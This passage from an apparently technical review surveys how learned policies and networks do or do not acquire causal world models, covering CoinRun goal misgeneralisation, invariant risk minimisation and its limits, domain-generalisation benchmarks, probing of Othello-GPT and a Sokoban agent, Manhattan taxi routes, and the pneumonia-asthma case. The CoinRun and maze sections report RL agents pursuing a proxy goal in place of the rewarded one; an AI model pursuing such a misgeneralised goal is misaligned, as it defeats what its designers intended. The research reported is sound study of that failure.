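Now suppose the clinic has a laboratory, but the log leaves out both the test orders and the results. The clone never learns to order the test and again reaches only 0.60. The recordings lack what the clone needs to learn, as they did for the padlock model, which could search for the code but was never shown an expert searching. Better records would fix this. Letting the clone order tests and learn from the results would also work, but it would then no longer be a model trained only on recordings.

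## Experiments that change the conditions after training

A policy that practises in its environment sees the results of its own actions, which avoids some of the problems of learning from recordings. But it can still learn the wrong cue if that cue and the right one always occur together in the environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game.

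### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the level. Langosco and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few layouts. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin on its way.

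In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward in training.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, by bumping into it. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent was merely better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

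Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced it a little.

They also tested which wrong cue the agent had learned. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, so it wasn't heading for the wall. The network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them across 950 images. The policy and the critic therefore relied on different cues, neither of which was the coin, even though they had learned from the same levels.

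### Why practice did not help

Suppose the agent has to work out which of two rules produces its reward:

| Level | What the agent does | Reward if the coin pays | Reward if the end pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reaches the end | 10 | 10 |
| Training | Gets stuck halfway | 0 | 0 |
| Test | Takes a coin halfway along | 10 | 0 |
| Test | Runs past the coin to the end | 0 | 10 |

In the training levels, the agent can move itself but not the coin, so the two rules agree whatever it does and exploration cannot distinguish them. The hospital system that experimented with treatments had the same limitation, because it never changed a patient's temperature.

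A transition model wouldn't have helped the CoinRun agent either. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and its goals to understanding the reward. The CoinRun agent could evidently handle new levels, but it couldn't learn from its experience what caused the reward.

When the training data are consistent with two rules, the network's learning biases determine which one it learns. In another experiment from the same paper, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, since training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered.

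An agent sometimes learns the wrong goal even though its experience could have ruled that goal out. In one game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. During training it had picked up many keys without being rewarded for them, but it had lost little reward by collecting them all.

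Armstrong and colleagues showed that an agent in CoinRun needed little extra information to learn the right goal. They tested their own proprietary algorithm, which compared unlabelled images from 50 test levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward rules. A person then looked at one image for each rule and picked the correct rule. After further training on that rule in the changed levels, the agent collected the coin 71.70% of the time. A version that pursued the average of the two rules, without human help, reached 65.42%. Unlike the original agent, both had trained in the changed levels, so the choice of rule doesn't account for the whole improvement.

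None of this conflicts with the theorem of Richens and Everitt, because an agent that fails after one change isn't robust in their sense.

### Moving the coin during training

The simplest remedy is to move the coin during training as well. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Ignoring the coin would have lost the agent at most 2% of its reward, but this was probably enough to change its behaviour because going for the coin loses no reward in the other 98% of levels.

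The changed training levels don't have to cover every situation in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region in the upper right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location unless the region was quite large. Going to the corner still took the agent close to the cheese, so it lost little by ignoring the cheese's exact position.

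In domain randomisation, engineers vary whatever might differ in use, such as colours, masses or friction, and train one policy on all the variants. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) used this method to train a robot arm to push an object to a target. Training took place only in a simulator whose physical properties kept changing, and the policy performed about as well on the real robot as in simulation.

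Randomising the coin's position is an intervention, and the designer performs it because the agent can't. The designer has to know that the coin's position may change, be able to change it in training, and know that the reward should move with the coin and not stay at the end of the level. If they randomised the colour of the diagonal line in the maze, they would be training the agent to go by its shape. The trained policy doesn't need a causal graph in either case.

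Designers can easily overlook a condition that they should vary during training. Ceriscioli and Mohan imagine a delivery rover that learned to drive in cities with mild weather and then has to work elsewhere, where friction, visibility and mechanical stress may all differ. A designer who had randomised only visibility would have no reason to expect the rover to cope with ice.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

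Designers often can't change the environment, but they may have data from several places or periods. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the differences between these datasets to identify which cues to trust. Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average error, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the target is the same in every training environment.

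Their small example has three variables. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. One could think of X₁ as rainfall, Y as the level of a river and X₂ as the reading of a gauge in the river. The task is to predict the level, with data from one environment where σ² is 10 and another where it is 20. The best linear predictions are:

| Inputs | Environment with σ² = 10 | Environment with σ² = 20 |
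|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| Gauge | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

IRM should choose the rule that uses rainfall, because only that rule is the same in both environments. Rainfall is also the only input that causes the level. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all environments exactly when it uses only the target's direct causes. They count every intervention on the other variables as an environment, as long as the target still depends on its causes in the same way on average.

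In the general method, Φ turns the raw input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and Rₑ is the average error in environment e. IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each environment e separately

This is hard to compute, so in practice Φ produces the whole prediction and w is a single multiplier fixed at 1. Training then minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

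The slope is zero if multiplying the predictions by a number slightly different from 1 would not improve them. For the rule 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂, the best multiplier is 1 when σ² = 10 but about 1.02 when σ² = 20, so the rule incurs a penalty. The engineer chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

Whether it is wise to ignore the gauge depends on what happens next. Here are the mean squared errors of two rules fitted with σ² = 10, one using rainfall alone and the other using both inputs:

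| Conditions of use | Rainfall alone | Rainfall and gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 10 | 0.9 |
| σ² rises to 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Variance of the gauge's noise rises from 1 to 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Gauge stuck at 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gauge reads the level with the wrong sign | 10 | 70 |

The gauge worked equally well in both training environments, yet IRM discards it because its best weight varied slightly between them. Discarding the gauge makes sense for someone who expects it to fail. Otherwise, it makes the predictions much worse, since the variance of the gauge's noise would have to rise twelvefold before ignoring the gauge improved the predictions.

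### A test where the colour reverses

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, except that they flipped a random quarter of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Colour is therefore a better cue than the digit in training and a terrible one afterwards. The accuracies, in percent, were:

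| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary training lost, even though the researchers had not specified colour as the cue to ignore. This is good evidence that the idea can work. But Arjovsky and colleagues designed the task so that the misleading cue was a single property, and its correlation with the label varied clearly between the training environments and reversed in the test.

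IRM doesn't produce a causal graph. Arjovsky and colleagues write that in most problems the graph isn't what people want, and that the aim is to find invariances that carry over to new examples.

### When the search for invariance fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM finds the right features. In their model, some hidden features have a fixed relation to the label, while others, called environmental features, vary in their relation to it between environments. The learner receives a mixture of both and has unlimited data from each training environment.

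If the mixture is linear, IRM succeeds when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant one. The coloured digits had two training environments and one environmental feature, colour, so they just met this condition. Photographs probably have a great many environmental features, such as background, lighting and camera angle. Arjovsky and colleagues had conceded that their guarantee needs a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation, though they often found two sufficient in experiments.

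The result for non-linear mixtures is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly matches the best invariant one on the training environments, so it incurs almost no penalty. On inputs far from those environments, however, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental correlations reverse at test time. IRM can't rule this predictor out because the penalty is measured only on the training data. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but not that training will find it, and training evidently didn't find it on the coloured digits. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several later methods based on the same idea.

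They also note that their model fits equally well if the label causes the invariant features. A feature can therefore be stable without causing the label, so finding stable features is not the same as learning what causes what.

### Benchmarks against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, built a common test called DomainBed because earlier comparisons had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings such as λ. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) used it to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best results on every dataset.

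*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives accuracies for five of these datasets, averaged over the choice of which domain to hold out for testing:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Average | 63.3 | 61.6 |

Most of the difference in the averages comes from DomainNet. On the other four datasets, IRM did about as well as ordinary training, averaging 68.5 against 68.9. Each dataset has four or six domains, so holding one out leaves only three or five training environments, far fewer than Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition is likely to require.

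Some later methods reportedly do better. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that most existing methods only match ordinary training on another benchmark, Wilds, but reports that its own method improves on ordinary training for almost every dataset. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that a method based on causal graphs was only competitive on average but was the most accurate in the worst domain. Worst-domain accuracy is arguably the fairer test, since the theory behind these methods concerns worst cases. But both results come from researchers testing their own methods, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* showed how much such comparisons depend on the details of the experiments.

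### Causal features in real tables

These methods may fail because they don't find the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the causes themselves. They took 16 tasks in health, employment, education, benefits and politics, using tables whose columns have clear meanings. For each task, they sorted the columns into groups based on published research. In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking count as causes, and high blood pressure counts as a consequence. Obesity is "arguably causal", because diabetes can also affect weight.

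They trained many kinds of model on each group and tested them both in the original domain and in a new one, such as people of a different race in the diabetes task. The main comparisons came out like this:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the new domain | All columns best, within the margin of error, in 16 of 16 tasks |
| Drop in accuracy from old domain to new | Significantly smaller with all columns than with causes alone in 7 of 16 |
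| Models using causes alone | Essentially predicted the most common label in 7 of 16 |
| Adding consequences to the causes | Improved accuracy in the new domain in 5 of 5 |
| IRM and four other causal methods | Never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns, in 8 tasks |

Hospital mortality was the only task where using causes alone led to a significantly smaller drop in accuracy. On that task, the model always predicted the most common label, which can keep accuracy stable even if the predictions aren't useful.

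Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some columns. Their strict causal group was also very small in some tasks, with five columns out of 7,491 for hospital mortality, so it must have left out real causes. The looser "arguably causal" group, which had 1,445 columns in that task, did better but still didn't beat using all the columns. They tested for mistakes by removing single columns from the causal group, adding single columns to the arguably causal group and trying 500 random subsets per task. Hardly any subset did better than all the columns together. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where dropping the column for the skill being tested helped. That skill is almost certainly a cause, so these exceptions don't favour causal features.

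These checks reduce the concern about individual errors, but they don't show that any group contained all the causes and nothing else. The columns may not include every cause, and hidden confounders may link the listed causes to the target. Either problem could make the relation between the listed causes and the target differ across domains. Engineers will usually face the same problems, so the result still seems a fair guide to what they can expect from picking causes out of a table.

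Software for finding causes did not help. One standard algorithm returned any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it returned the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year, which Nastl and Hardt regard as a consequence of unemployment.

### How much the conditions changed

The shifts in these tasks may also have been too mild for causal features to help. Nastl and Hardt largely accept this. In theory, causal features minimise the worst error over arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs, but this implies little about ordinary differences, such as those between two groups of patients. In their own simulations, causal features did best only after a strong shift. They argue that people who recommend causal methods should now produce real datasets where the methods succeed.

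They also give a simple reason why using every column can work. If two domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best prediction for each kind is the same in both. A flexible model with enough data and informative columns will get close to that prediction, whether the columns are causes or consequences of the outcome.

The experiments therefore disagree less than they seem to. High blood pressure remains a sign of diabetes in a new group of patients, and the river gauge remains useful when the rainfall changes, so a predictor that ignored such a cue would lose accuracy without gaining anything. In CoinRun, the correlation between the coin and the end of the level disappeared, while with the coloured digits the correlation reversed and ordinary training did worse than guessing. Even a weakened cue can be worth using, so relying on causes alone is better only when the shift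 is severe.

But severe shifts may be more common for policies than these tables suggest. A policy's actions can break the correlations it learned, as happened with the cloned drivers and the brake light, whereas predicting diabetes doesn't change who has it.

### A few labelled cases from the new conditions

Engineers often don't know in advance which kind of shift they will face, but they may be able to label a few cases after it happens. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study how much partial causal knowledge helps in that situation. The group includes Bareinboim, a proponent of causal methods, but they acknowledge that ordinary training often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons. The available data usually don't identify the invariant features, and even when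 they do, those features may predict poorly in the setting where people want to use them.

In one example, an engineer has a model that predicts skin cancer from causes and symptoms, and applies it to a population with a different skin tone. One symptom is known to change with skin tone, and a second may. The engineer can use the old data to train one predictor on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the second symptom. A small labelled sample from the new population then helps the engineer choose between them.

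For linear prediction, Kostin and colleagues prove that this works if the old dataset is large, the inputs have not changed too much, and the gap in error between the best candidate and the others is large enough compared with log(number of candidates)/(number of new labelled cases). Halving the gap roughly doubles the number of new cases required. In favourable conditions, the number needed is proportional to d, the number of features, instead of d/ε, where ε is the acceptable excess error. Ignoring constant factors, 20 features and ε = 0.01 would require about 20 cases instead of 2,000.

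Large shifts in the causal mechanisms tend to produce large gaps in accuracy between the candidates, so partial causal knowledge is most useful where the conditions have changed most. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate when the gap is too small. In that case, an engineer who chooses wrongly loses little accuracy, because the loss equals the gap.

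## Inspections of trained networks for an internal model

In the proofs that robust or goal-pursuing agents must have a model, an outside observer sees only the agent's choices. The experiments described so far also mostly tested policies by their behavior. Neither can establish whether a network contains a model and uses it to choose actions.

### A table with all the right answers

The robot at the sticky door, which opens on 70% of pushes, must choose between two goals. Its first turn selects the goal, left for at most k openings in a hundred pushes or right for more than k. A table with 101 rows, one for each k from 0 to 100, could list the better turn, which switches from right to left at k = 70. An outsider could work out the door's probability of opening from the table, but the robot only looks up a row, and nothing in the table predicts what a push will do.

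Richens and colleagues concede that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model. They add that the network's activations must encode the model too, because the activations determine the policy. This is correct, but it would also be true of a network that had only memorised the table.

They are still right that such a policy is at least as hard to learn as the model. Suppose the robot fills in the table by trial and error. At k = 69, turning left succeeds 45% of the time and turning right 55%. Telling these apart takes around 400 attempts of a hundred pushes each, and those 40,000 pushes are enough to estimate the door's probability to within half a percentage point. Learning the table therefore takes no less experience than estimating the probability, even if the robot never calculates it.

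A table and a model can differ in how much the robot has to correct when its environment changes. If someone oils the door so that it opens on 90% of pushes, a robot that stores the probability of the door opening has to correct one number, while a robot that stores the table has to correct 20 rows, from k = 70 to k = 89. Until it corrects them, it will turn left at k = 80, which now succeeds only 0.2% of the time.

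However, no table could cover every goal in the theorem. With 20 states and five actions, there are 100 state-action combinations, and any set of them can be the acceptable set for a simple goal, which gives about 10³⁰ possible sets. A network that handles a large share of these goals has to reuse the same computations for many of them. It could do that with a transition model or with a collection of rules of thumb.

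### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers look for a model inside a network in two main ways. In the first, called probing, they run the network on many inputs, record its activations, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some variable from them. In the hospital, the variable might be how severe a patient's disease is. A linear probe scores each possible value with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the value with the highest score.

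A successful probe doesn't prove much by itself. Every network carries some information about its inputs, and a powerful probe could compute the variable from that information. Richens and colleagues note that this makes it unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained network or on the raw input and compare the results. The network may also carry the variable without using it. The classifier that detected swapped actions in the memory of Yamin and colleagues' agents was a probe, so it could not show that the agents used that information.

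Activation intervention tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in it. Researchers change the activations until the probe gives a different value, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output fits the new value. If they changed "mild" to "severe" in a network that prescribes drugs to hospital patients and the prescription stayed the same, the network would not be using that representation of severity. The method applies do(X = x) to a variable inside the network instead of one in the environment.

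### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to a network that had learned Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, was a small language model with eight layers. Its training data did not include the board or the rules. Its vocabulary had one word for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, and it learned to predict the next move in a list.

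One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

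They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The error rates at the best layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the version trained on random games and found that whether the representation is linear depends on how the board is described. If the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe can read that directly. But the probe can't recover the disc's colour, because "black" means "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's turns, and no weighted sum of whose disc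 it is and whose turn it is can express this.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activations after the latest move, starting at the fourth layer, until the probe's output matched the new board. They had to repeat the adjustment at every later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. In 1,000 positions that can occur in real games, the predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, they averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

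This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, because a table of move sequences would have no entry for an impossible board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the probing to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar board features, and that they could match features to the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy. If the unsupervised result holds up, it reduces the worry that the probe computes the board state itself instead of reading it from the network.

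A board position is a state, and representing the current state is different from modeling how states change. Richens and colleagues count only the second as a world model, while Zhu's broader definition covers both. Othello-GPT comes closer to a transition model than a representation of one position would, because it can work out the board after any legal sequence of moves. Someone could append a candidate move to the sequence and read off the resulting board. But predicting a legal move doesn't require looking ahead, and the interventions tested only the next prediction, not whether the network would update an altered board correctly through later moves.

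### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Othello-GPT wasn't trained to win, so it didn't need to consider the consequences of its moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) inspects an agent trained to solve Sokoban puzzles, where it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid with walls. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. Its network keeps a block of activations for each square of the grid and updates them three times before each move.

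Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for two variables at each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both variables describe future actions, so their correct values are known only after the episode ends. Linear probes given only a square's 32 activations in one layer predicted both variables far better than probes given the raw input.

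To find out whether the agent uses these predictions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from random probes. The success rates over 200 levels of each type, in percent, were:

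| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes did better than the random controls in every case, though the controls' results had standard deviations of up to 38 points. The intervention marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest itself. This suggests the patterns feed into a process that constructs routes.

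Two further results support this. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate with each update, as if the plan was improving. They also examined the agent every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Standing still first began to help it solve more levels at about the point when the probes began to work well.

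The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of pictures of the decoded plans. In some of them, the agent first plans to push a box along a blocked route, then switches to a longer one. A plan covers only what the agent intends to do, whereas a transition model would predict the result of any action in any state. The agent must have some knowledge of how boxes move to find routes on new levels, but the interventions don't show what form that knowledge takes.

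The finding still counts against the view that model-free training produces only reflexes. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not imply it, because Sokoban's irreversible pushes violate one of the theorem's assumptions. The network's design probably helped, since its activations already form a grid like the board. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a different network in Sokoban and from the same kind of agent in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

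### Does the intervention test assume its answer?

Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to establish that an agent has a world model "risks circular reasoning". A network passes the test if it acts appropriately after an intervention sets a variable in its representation of the world. But according to Richens and Everitt, acting appropriately under interventions requires a causal model, so requiring that ability would amount to assuming that the agent has one.

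The warning is right about researchers who assume this consistency and then infer the agent's beliefs. It seems less damaging to the Othello experiment, because Li and colleagues measured the consistency, and the network could have failed the test. If its board representation had been an unused by-product, the average error would have stayed near 2.7. A test that only systems with a causal model can pass would be a good way to detect such models, as long as researchers don't assume the result.

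The main difficulty is interpreting failures. A network that fails may have no model, may use one inconsistently, or may store it in a form the probe missed. Changing the first layer of the Sokoban agent redirected the box in only 56% of levels, and that figure alone doesn't show which explanation applies. Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure, which queries an agent's choices, can miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly, though a probe might find it.

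Passing the test also doesn't establish as much as the theorem concludes. Richens and Everitt write that Othello-GPT uses a representation that can support generalisation under interventions, "much like a causal model". Li and colleagues found something like part of a causal graph. They changed one square at a time, and the squares that most affected a predicted move were the ones that made it legal. But the theorem requires good performance under every mixture of interventions on all the relevant variables.

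### Taxi routes without a coherent street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network can perform well with a faulty model of how states change. They trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

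The networks all did well by the usual standards. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has an internal model of the game. In a game where players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

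They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. A network that has learned the street map should treat them alike, which would give it a score of 1. They also forced the networks to take detours, by replacing each proposed turn with a random legal one with a fixed probability:

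| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Treats equivalent routes alike | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The training routes in the first row averaged about 40 steps. If the test routes were about as long, a 1% chance of a detour at each step would affect about a third of them. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so the network apparently failed on nearly every route with at least one detour.

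Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

Representing the current state is not enough to give a network an accurate model of its environment. A probe could recover the taxi's location from these networks' activations, but the networks could not reliably identify which streets led out of that location. The probing also involved no intervention, so it doesn't show that the networks used the location information.

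The network in the third row, trained on random walks, also had an incoherent map, yet it coped with detours on half of its turns. With detours on 75% of turns, it still completed 74% of routes. Random walks had exposed it to many situations that no shortest route includes, the same kind of coverage that helped the cloned drivers. A coherent map was evidently not necessary for this much robustness.

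Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests on both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately after such moves. The board representation that Li and colleagues found in the first version therefore accompanies robust behaviour, but a network trained only on expert play may not develop it to the same degree.

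### Orbits without forces

Oiling the door revealed the difference between a stored probability and a table because the robot had to adjust to something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test. They train a network further on a small dataset for a new task and examine how it generalizes to other cases. If the network relies on a particular world model, its predictions should depend on the variables in that model.

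Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of astronomy. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton explained the orbits by a force proportional to the masses of the sun and the planet and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

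They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. It predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly, even though it had seen 1% of the true values. In an experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different, nonsensical laws, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

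That comparison is not quite fair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's path hardly does. The network would have to infer the mass from tiny movements of the sun, and it received positions rounded to about 0.014 times the Earth-sun distance, while Jupiter moves the sun by only about a third of that. But the missing masses don't explain why three of the five laws leave out distance, which could be calculated from the positions.

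The same group applied this kind of test to Othello. They gave each board position a random label, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board and tended to give different labels to different boards. A transformer, the type of network used for Othello-GPT, did no better on either measure when it had first been trained to predict legal moves. When the group trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The networks had apparently recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

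This doesn't contradict the results of Li and colleagues' interventions, because a network could use its representation of the board to predict legal moves but not for other tasks. Li and colleagues tested the first use, and Vafa and colleagues tested the second.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) takes up the question of why the orbit network failed to learn forces, and emphasises the role of inductive biases. The problem is easy to see from the two ways of predicting an orbit. A network that can look back over hundreds of positions can fit an ellipse and continue it. A network that sees only the last two positions needs something closer to Newton's method, because over a short time step

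next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. Both methods predict undisturbed orbits well, so accuracy on such orbits can't show which one a network has learned. They would differ if the sun suddenly lost a fifth of its mass. Someone who knew the force law and the new mass could calculate the planet's new path at once, while someone who fitted ellipses would have to watch the planet for a while and start again.

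## Evidence from deployed medical and advertising systems

Medical predictions can fail when a hospital acts on them, because acting on a prediction changes the care it was based on.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients, for reasons described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

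The accuracy measure here is AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.

The project also tried a method that produces readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues, this care worked so well that their death rate was below average. A policy of sending asthmatics home because of their low risk would have removed the care that lowered it.

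The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also look low-risk because they get more aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could find the weight on asthma and change it. The networks never decided anyone's care, so the harm was foreseen rather than observed.

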